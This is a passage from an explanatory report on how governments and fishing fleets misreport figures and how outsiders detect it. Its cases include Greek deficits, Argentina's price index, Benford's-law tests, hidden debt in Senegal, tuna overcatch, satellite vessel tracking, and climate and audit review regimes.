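Falsification does not explain the whole increase. Eurostat did not examine plans, and the European Commission attributes the first jump to the economic crisis, overspending in an election year and accounting decisions, without saying how much each contributed. The estimate of 12¾% comes from a Council decision on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. In April an EU official told the news agency MNI (2010) that the rise to 13.6% was no surprise because the earlier figure had been a forecast, and that the numbers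 still did not include the Goldman Sachs swaps.

Eurostat knew that Greece's accounts were unreliable but still underestimated how much was missing. It warned that swaps and other open questions could add 0.3–0.5 percentage points to the deficit and 5–7 points to the debt. In October, it withheld the Greek figures while it checked the underlying public accounts with the Greek Statistical Office and the Greek Court of Auditors (Eurostat, 2010). The deficit then rose by 1.8 points, more than three times the top of the range. City A.M.'s *Greece's 2009 deficit is revised up for third time* reports that debt rose from 115% to 126.8% of GDP, also well above the range.

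Agence Europe's *First “reliable” Greek statistics in five years* (2010) reports that Eurostat used new auditing powers to calculate the November figures. A Commission spokesperson said the figures were the first in five or six years to come without "yes, buts".

### Argentina's price index

In early 2007 the Argentine government took control of the consumer price index. Guillermo Moreno, the secretary for domestic trade, pressed the national statistics institute, INDEC, to name the shops whose prices it sampled, and the government replaced the head of the index. *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo, 2021) lists both the attempts to identify the retailers and the intervention in INDEC.

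Statistical offices keep the shops they sample secret because an official who knew which ones they were could press them to hold down their prices. The index would then be too low even if everyone who calculated it were honest.

Argentina's government gained directly from understating inflation. In 2005 it had exchanged much of its defaulted debt for new bonds, and payments on many of the peso bonds rose with official inflation. Suppose it owes 100 billion pesos in such bonds for four years. At 20.1% inflation a year, the debt grows to about 208 billion. At an official rate of 8.5%, it grows to only about 139 billion, so the bondholders get a third less than they would under an accurate index.

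The manipulation could also cost the government money. The 2005 exchange included securities that paid out when the economy grew fast enough. Since statisticians adjust for inflation to calculate real growth, understating inflation can make growth look faster and trigger larger payments.

Private economists kept publishing higher estimates of inflation. In 2011 Moreno's office fined several consultancies 500,000 pesos each (more than $100,000 at the time) for using methods it called misleading. Opposition members of Congress, who had parliamentary immunity, responded by publishing an average of the private estimates. The fines made it riskier to contradict INDEC, but people could still see what shops charged.

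### Prices from online shops

Alberto Cavallo, an Argentine economist working in the United States, collected prices in a way that reduced the threat of fines. His software visited supermarket websites every day and copied each product's price from the page's code. If a tin of milk goes up from 100 pesos to 102 and a bag of rice stays at 50, an index that gives them equal weight rises by 1%. The same calculation with thousands of products gives a daily measure of inflation. His website Inflación Verdadera ("true inflation") published food indexes from 2007, using prices from two large supermarkets in Buenos Aires and the methods INDEC had used before the intervention.

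*Online and official price indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) tested the method in five countries, using online prices from the largest supermarket in each between October 2007 and March 2011. In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, the online index came close to official inflation. In Argentina, annual inflation averaged 20.1% in the online index and 8.5% in the official one. Compounded over the period, those rates give total inflation of about 87% and 32%, which may be why Cavallo describes the online rate as nearly three times the official one.

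Supermarket prices leave out bus fares, electricity and housing. Argentina subsidised transport and energy heavily in those years, so an honestly compiled index of all household spending might have risen more slowly than supermarket prices. That could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. The method worked in the four other Latin American countries, and a Di Tella University survey, which Cavallo also cites, found that Argentines perceived much higher inflation than the government reported.

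The Billion Prices Project, the research group that grew out of this work, also found that dividing the online rate by three gave the best approximation of the official rate. Differences in coverage between the two indexes would be unlikely to produce such a regular ratio. It seems more likely that somebody scaled down the true rate, although the ratio alone doesn't prove it.

### What first digits can reveal

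When outsiders have no prices or invoices to compare, they can look for signs of invention in the reported figures, much as the whale lengths that bunched just above the legal minimum gave the whalers away. One test uses Benford's law, which the astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed in 1881 and the physicist Frank Benford later rediscovered. In many large collections of real figures, the share that begin with the digit k is close to

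P(k) = log₁₀(1 + 1/k)

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share | 30.1% | 17.6% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.6% |

Steady growth shows why small first digits are more common. A budget that grows by 5% a year takes about 14 years to go from 1 billion to 2 billion, and its first digit is 1 the whole time. It takes less than two and a half years to go from 8 billion to 9 billion. People who make up figures tend to spread the first digits more evenly, so too few of their numbers start with 1 and too many start with 8 or 9.

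In *Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data*, Rauch, Göttsche and colleagues (2011) tested the deficit-related data EU governments had sent to Eurostat against Benford's law. Greece's figures deviated from the law more than those of any other euro country. Because the study came after Greece's misreporting was exposed in 2009, this result is weaker evidence for the test than a prediction would have been.

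The test can miss falsified figures and flag honest ones. Crossing Wall Street's *Benford’s Law and Greece* quotes Harford's warning that the monthly returns invented by the fraudster Bernard Madoff fitted Benford's law. Romania, Latvia and Belgium also stood out in the EU data, which is a reason to check their accounts more closely but doesn't prove that anyone falsified them. Some honest data don't follow the law, such as prices that cluster just below a round number or quantities with a legal maximum.

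The test is also weak when most of the figures are true. If somebody made up every number in a set, with all nine first digits equally common, the test would need about 40 numbers for an 80% chance of detecting the fraud at the usual 5% significance level. If only one number in ten were invented, it would need about 3,700. The test would have missed Greece's false interest figure in any case, because €45 million and €495 million both begin with a 4. It also can't detect omitted figures, such as unrecorded hospital bills.

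In a follow-up study, *Deficit versus social statistics*, Rauch, Göttsche and colleagues (2014) compared deficit data with social security statistics, which governments have less reason to falsify. In all but one of the 27 member states, the social security figures were considerably closer to Benford's law. They infer a widespread tendency to report incorrect deficit data. But deficits are the difference between revenue and spending and can be positive or negative, while counts of people or benefits usually behave more regularly. Some of the gap could therefore exist even if every government reported honestly.

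### How the EU and the IMF responded

In July 2010 the EU gave Eurostat much of the authority that member states had refused it in 2005. The European Commission's *On the quality of fiscal data reported by Member States in 2010* (2011) discusses the amended regulation, which lets Eurostat examine the accounts behind a country's report, including those of local governments and social security funds. A 2011 law also allowed fines of up to 0.2% of GDP for governments that misrepresent their deficit or debt, deliberately or through serious negligence.

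Greece escaped these fines because its false reports came before the law. The EU first imposed one in 2015, when it fined Spain €18.9 million because the region of Valencia had left health spending out of its accounts. In 2018 it fined Austria €26.8 million over understated debt in the state of Salzburg. In both cases the national government was liable for what regional officials had done. Spain's fine was about a hundredth of the maximum. In the disclosure condition, fines of this size add little to the penalty for being caught. The right to inspect the underlying accounts probably deters more, since it raises the probability of detection.

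The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, requires its members to supply accurate economic data. In February 2013, six years after the intervention in INDEC, it censured Argentina for failing to do so. The censure was a formal declaration and carried no fine. Argentina had repaid its IMF loans in 2006, so the IMF had little to withhold. Argentina introduced a new price index in January 2014, but the IMF didn't lift the censure until November 2016, after a new government had rebuilt INDEC.

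### The prosecution of Andreas Georgiou

In August 2010 Andreas Georgiou, an economist who had spent two decades at the IMF, became head of Greece's new independent statistical authority. Three months later he sent Eurostat figures that put the 2009 deficit at 15.4%. The Eurogroup (2010), the finance ministers of the euro countries, noted that Eurostat had validated the figures and that the method fully complied with European standards.

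Greek prosecutors accused Georgiou of inflating the deficit and so helping to justify harsher spending cuts. Courts eventually cleared him of this main charge, after prosecutors had revived it several times. In 2017 an appeal court convicted him of breach of duty and gave him a suspended two-year sentence because he had sent the figures to Eurostat without first putting them to a vote of the authority's board. European statistical rules give the head of a statistical office sole responsibility for such decisions, and a vote would probably not have made the deficit figure more accurate. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Greece had denied him a fair hearing on the breach of duty charge. Georgiou also defended the revised figures in a statement, and lost a civil case over it to a former official of the old statistical service.

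The prosecutors' suspicion of Georgiou was not absurd, since in October 2009 the finance ministry had tried to assign hospital bills to a single year. But Eurostat had examined the accounts behind Georgiou's figures and found nothing similar. He was prosecuted, while nobody went to prison for the false figures of earlier years, so an official who compared the two outcomes would have learned that it was safer to leave a false record alone. The EU's fines cannot change that incentive, because the country pays them and they do not protect the person who signs the report.

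### Senegal's hidden debt

Senegal's false accounts also came to light after a change of government. In 2024 its new leaders accused former president Macky Sall's administration of hiding the true state of the budget. The IMF later put the 2023 deficit at 12.3% of GDP, while Sall's government had reported 4.9%, according to Africanews' *Senegal and IMF agree new $2.2 billion loan programme* (2026). The 7.4-point gap is almost three times Greece's revision for 2008. The IMF had its own money at stake, having approved a $1.8 billion programme for Senegal in 2023, but it did not find the missing debt in time. It suspended the programme after the disclosure.

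If a country draws on an IMF loan on the basis of false data, the IMF can demand early repayment. Its executive board can waive this, for instance if the government has since taken corrective measures, and Senegal is asking for such a waiver. A waiver resembles the discount for confession that Kaplow and Shavell recommend, but it can't remove most of the cost of disclosure, which belongs to the concealment value. Lenders charge Senegal more because its debt is larger than they had thought, at 132% of GDP by the end of 2024. The government has had to rely largely on the regional bond market, which is more expensive than official loans, and in August 2026 the rating agency Moody's downgraded it again.

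On 1 September 2026, nearly two years after the suspension, IMF staff and the government agreed on a new three-year programme worth $2.2 billion. The board still had to approve it, allAfrica's *Senegal and IMF Strike $2.2bn Deal* (2026) notes. An IMF assessment published that month found that Senegal's economic statistics broadly met international standards but its fiscal data still had important weaknesses in coverage and reliability, according to XOL Africa's *IMF flags gaps in Senegal’s economic statistics* (2026).

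Domestic politics have slowed the deal. President Bassirou Diomaye Faye dismissed his prime minister, Ousmane Sonko, in May. Sonko, who opposes any debt restructuring, then became speaker of parliament. On 3 November parliament rejected the revised 2026 budget without a debate, and on 19 November Faye enacted it by decree. Africanews' *Senegal president bypasses parliament to advance $2.2 billion IMF bailout* (2026) describes the decree as crucial to unlocking the loan.

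The IMF's spokesperson had said a week earlier that the board needed a completed budget framework, completed corrective measures on the misreported debt, and financing assurances from Senegal's partners. *Traitement de la dette sénégalaise* (Sane, 2026) reported that November passed without approval. By 3 December, Senegal's government lenders had reportedly formed a committee led by China and France to negotiate the debt. The committee could supply the financing assurances, but *Senegal Creditors Reportedly Form Debt Panel* (The Rio Times, 2026) found no official who would confirm that it had been formed.

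## Fish catch reports and satellite tracking of vessels

Often the only record of what a boat catches at sea is the one its own crew keeps, whereas a government's debts are also recorded by the banks and suppliers it owes. Outsiders can check the crew's reports by counting the fish when it reaches ports and markets, or by tracking boats by satellite. Market records have exposed very large false reports, though in the best-known case this took about fifteen years. Satellite tracking is much faster, but it shows where a boat went and very little about what it caught.

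### From logbook to world total

The skipper of a licensed commercial boat usually records each day's catch in a logbook, with the species, estimated weight, position and number of hooks or hauls. At the port, a buyer or official weighs the fish and fills in a landing record. The national fisheries department adds up these records, estimates the catch of boats that file none, and sends yearly totals to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which combines them into the only global database of fish catches.

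A crew can falsify the logbook by leaving fish out, naming another species or giving a false position. It can also transfer fish at sea to a refrigerated carrier ship, where illegal fish mix with legal ones before anyone weighs them. The department's estimates can also be wrong or manipulated. Suppose samplers at one port find that small boats land an average of 40 kg a day. If the register lists 500 boats and each fishes 200 days a year, the official catch is 4,000 tonnes. If 200 unregistered boats also fish there at the same rate, the true catch is 5,600 tonnes. An official who wants a better result for the port can report 5,000 tonnes by assuming 250 fishing days.

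Governments may also know more than they report. *Catch reconstructions reveal that global marine fisheries catches are higher than reported* (Pauly and Zeller, 2016) notes that some countries send FAO a stripped-down version of the data their own research institutes hold. FAO cannot verify its members' figures even when it suspects they are wrong, according to The Irish Times' *Something fishy about the figures*.

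### Inflated catches in China

Fleets under quotas have a reason to underreport their catch, while officials with production targets have a reason to overreport it. In the 1990s, local officials in China supplied the catch figures and could win promotion by exceeding their fish production targets.

In 2001 Reg Watson and Daniel Pauly of the University of British Columbia published a test of those figures in *Nature*. They modelled how much fish each part of the ocean should yield, given its depth, productivity and other features. They expected China's 1999 catch to be about 5.5 million tonnes, but China had reported about 10 million. According to The Irish Times, FAO's world total had been rising slowly, but the total with corrected figures for China and a few other countries had been falling since 1988.

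Richard Grainger, head of FAO's fisheries data unit, told Science News (*Fishy data hid decline in global catch*) that the discrepancies mattered mainly for China's own coastal fisheries, because China was not an important exporter of food fish. He was in China at the time, helping the authorities improve the statistics. His answer overlooks the firms and banks that rely partly on the world catch trend when deciding whether to pay for new boats.

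The model is weaker evidence than a measurement, since very heavy fishing could push a real catch above the expected level for a while. But Chinese boats' catch rates also pointed to over-reporting, and other food industries in China had similarly inflated their output. The central government seems to have suspected this too, because it announced a policy of zero growth in catches partly to stop local officials from exaggerating. Reported catches then levelled off, but this doesn't show that they had become accurate, because officials given that target had good reason to report that they had met it.

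### Southern bluefin tuna in Japan's markets

Southern bluefin tuna is prized for sashimi, and most of the catch is sold in Japan. Australia, Japan and New Zealand agreed on catch limits from 1985. At first the limits were too high to restrict Japan's longliners, boats that trail a long line with thousands of baited hooks. In 1989 the three countries cut the total by about half, and in 1993 they set up the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT).

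Concerns about unreported catches arose almost at once. Polacheck and Davies (2008), in *Considerations of the Implications of Large Unreported Catches of Southern Bluefin Tuna*, report that they led to little action. In December 1996 a surveillance flight found at least 50 longliners, 40 of them identified as Japanese, in an area that Japan had closed to fishing. Japan tightened its rules somewhat, but the commission took no substantial steps to improve monitoring. A few years later the commission's scientists received an analysis of Japanese market sales, but its authors withdrew it because the statistics were so hard to interpret. In 2005 Australia presented a new analysis, and Japan agreed to an independent review of the markets.

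The reviewers had to estimate the catch from auction records. Suppose that auctions record sales of 9,000 tonnes in a year, including 900 tonnes of fish already sold at another market. That leaves 8,100 tonnes. Supermarkets also buy directly from importers and fleets, so if auctions handle 60% of the trade, total sales are 13,500 tonnes. Subtracting 4,000 tonnes of farmed fish and other countries' reported catches leaves 9,500 tonnes, which is 3,500 more than a quota of 6,000. But if auctions handle 80% of the trade, the excess is only 125 tonnes.

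The share of fish that bypasses the auctions was also one of the most critical assumptions in the real estimate, and there was little direct evidence for it. The panel couldn't agree on all the details, so it gave two sets of figures. Because its report is confidential, outsiders have to rely on the commission's summaries.

Both sets of figures implied an unreported catch of about 178,000 tonnes in 1985–2005. In 1994–2005, catches exceeded the members' quotas by about 133,000 tonnes. The timing fits the incentive to conceal. In 1984–88, before the limits restricted the fleet, sales roughly matched reported catches. From 1990 on, the unreported catch exceeded Japan's entire reported catch.

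It is less certain who caught the fish. In a statement carried by World Fishing, Australia's fisheries minister spoke of a "Japanese overcatch" of up to 178,000 tonnes, worth $6–8 billion. The commission's scientists only assumed that Japanese boats had taken a significant part of it. In CCSBT's *Review of Japanese SBT Fisheries in the 2005 Fishing Season*, Japan admitted catching 7,855 tonnes that year, 1,790 more than its allocation. The market figures imply an average excess of about 11,000 tonnes a year, six times as much. However, Polacheck and Davies point out that nobody had reported substantial fishing in the main grounds by fleets from outside the commission's present membership.

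Observers had sailed on some of the Japanese boats and noticed nothing wrong. Boats with observers reported about the same catch rates as boats without them, and slightly higher rates than the observers recorded. This suggests that crews logged their catches fairly honestly while they fished legally, and took the extra tuna elsewhere or out of season, possibly on voyages without observers. Japan's official seasons covered at most 36% of the days on which the registered boats could have fished. After 1989 the fleet also reported much more fishing in a part of the eastern Indian Ocean that Japan had never formally closed, enough to account for most or all of the missing tuna. Crews could have recorded this tuna as bigeye, which is hard to tell apart from southern bluefin once gutted and frozen.

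### What the tuna commission did

In October 2006 Japan accepted a southern bluefin tuna quota of 3,000 tonnes a year for five years, down from 6,065, after admitting that it had overfished (The Japan Times' *Tuna shortage to hit next year* (2006)). South Korea and Taiwan each took a 12% cut, while Australia kept its 5,265 tonnes, which drew criticism in an Inter Press Service report. Australia's fleet nets young tuna and fattens them in cages, and a second review in 2006 looked at whether this farming could hide an overcatch (New Zealand Ministry of Fisheries' *Southern Bluefin Tuna (STN)*).

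Japan's cut adds up to about 15,300 tonnes over five years, or 12% of the excess since 1994. Even if Japanese boats took only half of that excess, they gave back less than a quarter of what they had gained. A fleet that had foreseen this in 1990 would have gained by cheating, even if it had been certain of eventually being caught.

The changes in monitoring probably matter more for the future. Japan gave each boat its own quota, made crews tag every southern bluefin, and limited landings to eight ports, where officials inspect them all. Violators can face a ban on leaving harbour, a fine and up to two years in prison, according to the NZ Herald. These rules resemble the audit powers that Eurostat obtained after the Greek scandal, except that the inspectors work for the country whose catch they check. The commission hired an outside firm in 2013 to assess each member's system, though, according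 to the Australian industry association ASBTIA. ASBTIA also lists a Japanese quota of 6,117 tonnes for 2018–2020, slightly above the old one.

### Estimating the catch nobody reported

The tuna review covered one expensive species with one main market. Pauly and Zeller tried to estimate the unreported catch of all marine fish in every country from 1950 to 2010. Their method, catch reconstruction, starts with the figures a country sent to FAO and adds estimates for whatever is missing. If a country reports nothing for a fishery known to exist, the database effectively contains a zero, which is almost certainly wrong. The researchers replace it with an estimate based on data such as local seafood consumption, fuel use, or the number of boats and their usual catch.

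According to FAO's figures, the world catch peaked at 86 million tonnes in 1996 and then fell by 0.38 million tonnes a year. The reconstructed catch peaked at 130 million tonnes in the same year and then fell by 1.22 million tonnes a year, more than three times as fast.

Much of the gap comes from omissions and poor measurement rather than lying. FAO's database covers landings and deliberately leaves out discards, the unwanted fish that crews throw back, usually dead. Pauly and Zeller estimate discards at about 10 million tonnes a year in 2000–2010. Their estimates for each kind of fishing add up to roughly 110 million tonnes for 2010, compared with 77 million reported, so discards make up nearly a third of the difference. Much of the rest comes from small-scale, subsistence and recreational fishing, which many governments barely measure.

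Better reporting can make the reported trend less accurate. Suppose a country's industrial catch falls from 80 to 70 while its small boats keep catching 20. The government at first counts only 5 of those 20, but later counts 15. Its reported total stays at 85, although the true catch has fallen from 100 to 90. Pauly and Zeller think something like this partly hid the decline in the world's industrial catch. Governments avoid this problem in their greenhouse gas inventories by recalculating earlier years.

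Other fisheries scientists objected to the study. Ray Hilborn of the University of Washington argued that it revealed nothing new about the state of fish stocks, since catches also fall when governments restrict fishing. FAO scientists defended their database in the journal *Marine Policy* in 2017. Country specialists have also disputed the assumptions behind individual reconstructions, such as the one for Senegal.

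Pauly and Zeller had partly answered Hilborn in the original paper. When they left out the United States, northwestern Europe, Australia and New Zealand, where quotas are most common, the rest of the world's catch still fell by 1.01 million tonnes a year. They also argue that governments usually impose low quotas because of earlier overfishing. On uncertainty, they reply that official figures also rest on samples and assumptions, and that governments publish them without a margin of error.

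That reply is fair about the level of the catch, which is very likely higher than FAO's total. The exact rate of decline is less certain because it depends on rough estimates of discards and small-scale fishing. A minor problem is that Pauly's two studies give different years for the start of the decline, 1988 and 1996. A reconstruction can show that a country's report is incomplete, but it would be poor evidence that a particular ministry committed fraud.

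### How vessel tracking works

Three systems supply most of the data on where fishing boats go. Ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which was originally meant to prevent collisions. Receivers on shore and on satellites pick up the signal. A vessel monitoring system (VMS), usually a condition of a fishing licence, sends the boat's position to the authorities at regular intervals. Radar satellites send out pulses and record the echoes from ships' hulls, day or night and through cloud.

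| System | Who gets the data | Does it identify the boat? | How a boat can evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIS | Anyone with a receiver | Yes, if the signal is honest | Switch it off or broadcast a false position |
| VMS | The authorities, who often keep it private | Yes | Tamper with the device or fish without a licence |
| Radar satellite | Anyone, in the case of Europe's Sentinel-1 | No, it gives only position and rough size | Be small, or be elsewhere when the satellite passes |

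Software can infer from a boat's AIS track when it is fishing. A trawler drags its net slowly back and forth, while a longliner lays its line and then returns along it to haul the fish. Programmers train the software on tracks that experts have labelled. A radar image shows a ship at a single moment, so the software has to rely on other clues, such as the ship's length and location.

Analysts then calculate where every ship with an AIS signal should have been when the satellite passed, and match those positions to the radar echoes. An echo with no match comes from a ship that does not appear in public tracking data.

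*Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) uses satellite radar to map vessels in the world's coastal waters in 2017–2021. The radar detected more than 70% of 25-metre vessels and more than 90% of those 50 metres or longer. Two satellites together passed over most places about every six days. A 25-metre boat that spent one day in closed waters would therefore have about a 12% chance of being detected (0.7 × 1/6). Over 20 separate days, the chance of at least one detection would rise to about 92%, provided the crew didn't plan around the satellites' predictable orbits. If the boat was detected, the radar image still would not show whose it was.

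### What the satellites found

Paolo and colleagues found that 72–76% of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking (AIS) data, compared with 21–30% of other ships. AIS data alone had suggested that Europe and Asia did similar amounts of fishing, but radar data indicated that 70% of the world's fishing vessels were in Asia.

An untracked boat may be fishing legally. Many countries don't require AIS on fishing boats, and some untracked boats report to their governments through a VMS. Satellites receive AIS signals poorly in crowded Asian waters, and some governments restrict the data from receivers on shore. The researchers counted more than 20 untracked fishing vessels a week in Australia's Great Barrier Reef Marine Park, but commercial fishing is legal in much of the park.

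Farther out to sea, the share of fishing done by boats without a tracking signal varies a lot by region. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* (Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues, 2022) estimated that these boats made up about 35% of longline activity north of Madagascar, but only 10% near French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands.

A fishing vessel that switches off its AIS signal is more suspicious than one that never had AIS. In a 2022 paper in *Science Advances*, Heather Welch and colleagues looked for long gaps in AIS tracks where reception was good. They estimated that crews hid up to 6% of the activity of fishing vessels that use AIS by disabling their devices. The gaps clustered near the edges of national waters, especially off Argentina and West Africa, and near places where boats transfer fish to carrier ships. Some crews had innocent reasons, such as hiding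 from pirates or keeping a good fishing spot from competitors.

The clearest case of large-scale illegal fishing comes from North Korean waters. In a 2020 study, also in *Science Advances*, Jaeyoon Park and colleagues combined AIS, radar and two kinds of optical image and found that more than 900 vessels of Chinese origin fished there in 2017 and more than 700 in 2018. UN sanctions had by then barred North Korea from selling fishing rights. Park's team estimated the squid catch at more than 164,000 tonnes, worth over $440 million, which was about as much as Japan and South Korea caught together.

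That study covered the waters east of the peninsula. Paolo and colleagues later found that most of the undisclosed fishing was on the western side, which had the highest density of fishing vessels in the world in 2017–2019. The number of boats there peaked each May, when China closes its own waters to fishing. The number fell by 85% when North Korea shut its borders during the pandemic. No one has shown that satellite monitoring has an effect nearly that large.

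Two studies published in *Science* in 2025 found different levels of industrial fishing in protected areas, largely because many such areas allow it. Raphael Seguin and colleagues found industrial fishing vessels in nearly half of the coastal reserves they examined, and about two-thirds of those vessels were untracked. Jennifer Raynor and colleagues found very little industrial fishing in reserves that ban it outright, with about a ninth as many vessels per square kilometre as in unprotected national waters. The second result suggests that bans often work, though some governments may have placed their strictest reserves where few boats wanted to fish anyway.

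### What a track can prove

Satellites cannot show the species or weight of the fish in a hold, or what the crew threw back, much as an image of a data centre shows the building but not the computation inside. The tonnage in the North Korean study is an estimate based on the number of boats and each boat's likely catch. Most boats shorter than 15 metres do not show up on radar, so satellites are little help in measuring the small-scale catch that FAO's figures omit.

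Satellite tracks are most useful for checking the positions in a logbook. If a crew claimed to have caught bigeye in the Indian Ocean while its boat was in closed southern bluefin grounds, a track would show that the claim was false. An inspector would still have to identify and weigh the fish at the port. Cheating is harder with both checks than with either alone, because the position, species and weight all have to match the logbook.

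Tracking has led to some penalties. In 2015 Kiribati used AIS data to show that a tuna boat, the *Marshalls 203*, had fished in a newly closed reserve, and the owner paid a $1 million fine and a further $1 million. But that boat had left its signal on, and fining boats that broadcast may lead others to switch their signals off. There is much less evidence that tracking has changed the behaviour of whole fleets.

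### What the WTO agreement asks governments to report

Many governments subsidise the fleets whose catches they are supposed to police. The World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies, in force since 15 September 2025, bans subsidies to any vessel or operator found to have fished illegally or without reporting. It also restricts subsidies for fishing overfished stocks and for fishing on the high seas where no regional body has authority.

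Article 8 of the agreement, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Protocol amending the Marrakesh Agreement establishing the World Trade Organization* (2022), requires each member to state what kind of fishing a subsidy supports. Members have to report other facts only "to the extent possible": the state of the fish stock, the conservation measures in place, the size of the fleet, the names of the vessels that benefit, and their catch by species. These are the facts an outsider would most need to compare with satellite tracks and landing records. The article also does not require members to provide confidential information.

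Mazzotti (2022) acknowledges that the softer wording addresses a real concern of developing countries, which often lack the staff to file full notifications, but criticises it as vague. A rich government with something to hide can also use that wording to avoid filing them.

Members must also submit a yearly list of the vessels and operators they have found to be fishing illegally. Under a footnote, no member has to investigate anyone or make such a finding. A government that finds against one of its own subsidised boats has to stop the subsidy, so it has a reason not to investigate. A coastal state or a regional fisheries body can make the finding instead, which helps if it can identify the boat. Other members may ask for more information, and the government must reply in writing as quickly as possible.

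By late October 2026, 28 WTO members had submitted 78 notifications, according to the WTO's *Members review 34 notifications, share experiences at Fisheries Subsidies Committee* (2026). World Trade Scanner's *WTO Fisheries Subsidy Panel Holds First Meet* reported in May that 119 members had accepted the fisheries subsidies agreement, so fewer than a quarter had filed anything. The committee's first review covered lists of illegal vessels from 11 members, including China and landlocked Switzerland.

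WTO members must report the details of their fishing subsidies in the general subsidy notification they are already required to file every two years, but a shrinking share of members file it. WTO's *Transparency remains core priority in work of subsidies committee* (2026) reports that 73 members had filed their 2025 notifications by 30 October 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, and 93 had not. The share that filed fell from 77% for 1995 to 44% for 2025. The first notifications to fall due since the fisheries agreement took effect must be filed by 30 June 2027.

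## Who reviews a report and who pays the auditor

Governments that review a fishing-subsidy notification can question the government that filed it, but they can't inspect that country's catch. Other checks on self-reports give the reviewer more access, though in some of them the party being reviewed chooses and pays the reviewer. The table compares three common kinds of checks.

| Kind of check | What the checker sees | Who usually chooses and pays the checker | How a false report can survive |
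|---|---|---|---|
| Review of documents | The report and the reporter's answers to questions | The body that runs the agreement | The reviewer never measures the reported quantity |
| Audit by a hired third party | The site and samples taken there | The party under audit | The auditor writes what the client wants |
| Automatic measurement | Readings that a sensor sends straight to the overseer | The overseer | Somebody tampers with the sensor or moves the activity elsewhere |

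### What Paris reviewers may ask

In 2018, governments agreed how experts would review countries' reports under the Paris Agreement. The UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018) requires reviewers to work in a "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive manner, respectful of national sovereignty". They may check whether a report follows the reporting rules, consider a country's progress towards its own climate target, ask for more information and list areas for improvement. They must not make political judgments or assess whether the target, the country's policies or the aid it gives to other countries is adequate.

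A developing country that lacks capacity may follow looser rules. For instance, it can give closer treatment to the sources behind 85% of its emissions instead of 95%. The country decides for itself whether it needs this flexibility, and reviewers may not question the decision. Poor countries therefore don't have to prove that they lack capacity, but nobody is allowed to check this part of the report.

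A country's first report normally leads to a visit, which requires the government's consent. The UN climate secretariat agrees the dates at least 14 weeks ahead, and the review team should send its first questions four weeks ahead. Sweden's visit took place in Stockholm from 24 to 28 March 2025, according to UNFCCC's *Technical Experts Reviews of Biennial Transparency Reports under the Enhanced Transparency Framework* (2026). Developing countries that need flexibility can choose a review at a central location instead. A government can enter "C", for confidential, in place of an emissions figure, and can show reviewers information that they must not publish. The government comments on a draft before the final review report appears on the secretariat's website.

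The reviewers are fairly independent of the government they review. The secretariat picks them from a roster of experts nominated by governments and international organisations. Each team has one lead reviewer from a developed country and one from a developing country, and no team reviews the same country twice in a row. The main weakness of these reviews, as in the diesel example, is that the reviewers see only what the government shows them.

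### Did reviews improve the inventories?

Developed countries went through a similar review every year before the Paris Agreement. In *Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?*, Pulles (2016) surveyed reviewers and secretariat staff and estimated that each year's roughly 40 reviews took about 4,000 working days in total. Pulles, who had been a lead reviewer, then compared the figures governments submitted each year from 2010 to 2014 for their 2008 emissions.

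If reviewers had found serious errors, the later figures for 2008 should have differed substantially from the earlier ones. Outside land use, most changes in a sector's total were between 0.03% and 3%, and increases were about as common as decreases. The changes stayed within the uncertainty that governments reported, generally 3–8% of the national total. Land-use figures varied far more. Five countries, including Germany and Australia, reported net emissions from land in some submissions and net removals in others, and successive review teams accepted both.

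Pulles concludes that the reviews did not significantly change the totals, but credits them with better documentation, greater confidence in the data and some deterrence of cheating. Deterrence is plausible, but Pulles could not test it without a group of similar unreviewed countries. The reviews had also been running since the early 2000s, so they may already have removed the largest errors. Stable figures could mean that governments were honest, or that a government repeated the same false figure every year. The reviewers could not tell which, because they checked inventories against the reporting rules and not against independent measurements.

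Pulles suggests that reviewers save time by ignoring any problem that would change the total by less than half or a third of its uncertainty. That makes sense for honest errors, which partly cancel out, but it would let a dishonest government hide emissions below the threshold. A country that emits 500 million tonnes with an uncertainty of 6% could leave out almost 15 million tonnes and stay below half the uncertainty.

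It is too early to judge the Paris reviews in the same way, because any improvement would show only in the second round of reports. Experts had completed 50 reviews by the end of 2025, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Country reviews strengthen global climate transparency*. EnviroNews Nigeria counts 25 of the 29 completed in the first half of that year as visits.

The workload is already a problem. *Transparency Outlook* (Jigme, 2026) counts 129 first reports. If reviewing each one takes between 83 working days (Pulles's estimate for a centralised review) and 150 (for a visit), the first round alone will take roughly 11,000 to 19,000 days. Gillenwater (2019) warned in *What reforms does the UNFCCC Expert Review Process need* that a key part of the Paris framework would break down without reform. Governments have to review the rules for the first time by 2028, according to C2ES's *Assessing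 the Mandate for MPG Review* (2026).

### The Gujarat audit trial

An auditor who visits a factory and samples its smoke and waste water can catch violations that someone who only reads documents would miss. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the High Court has required highly polluting plants to submit such audits since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year. As safeguards, the court limited auditors to three consecutive years with the same plant and allowed the state regulator to cancel the licence of any auditor who filed false reports.

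Nobody involved trusted the audit results. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported readings they had never taken.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for two years. The other 240 continued as before.

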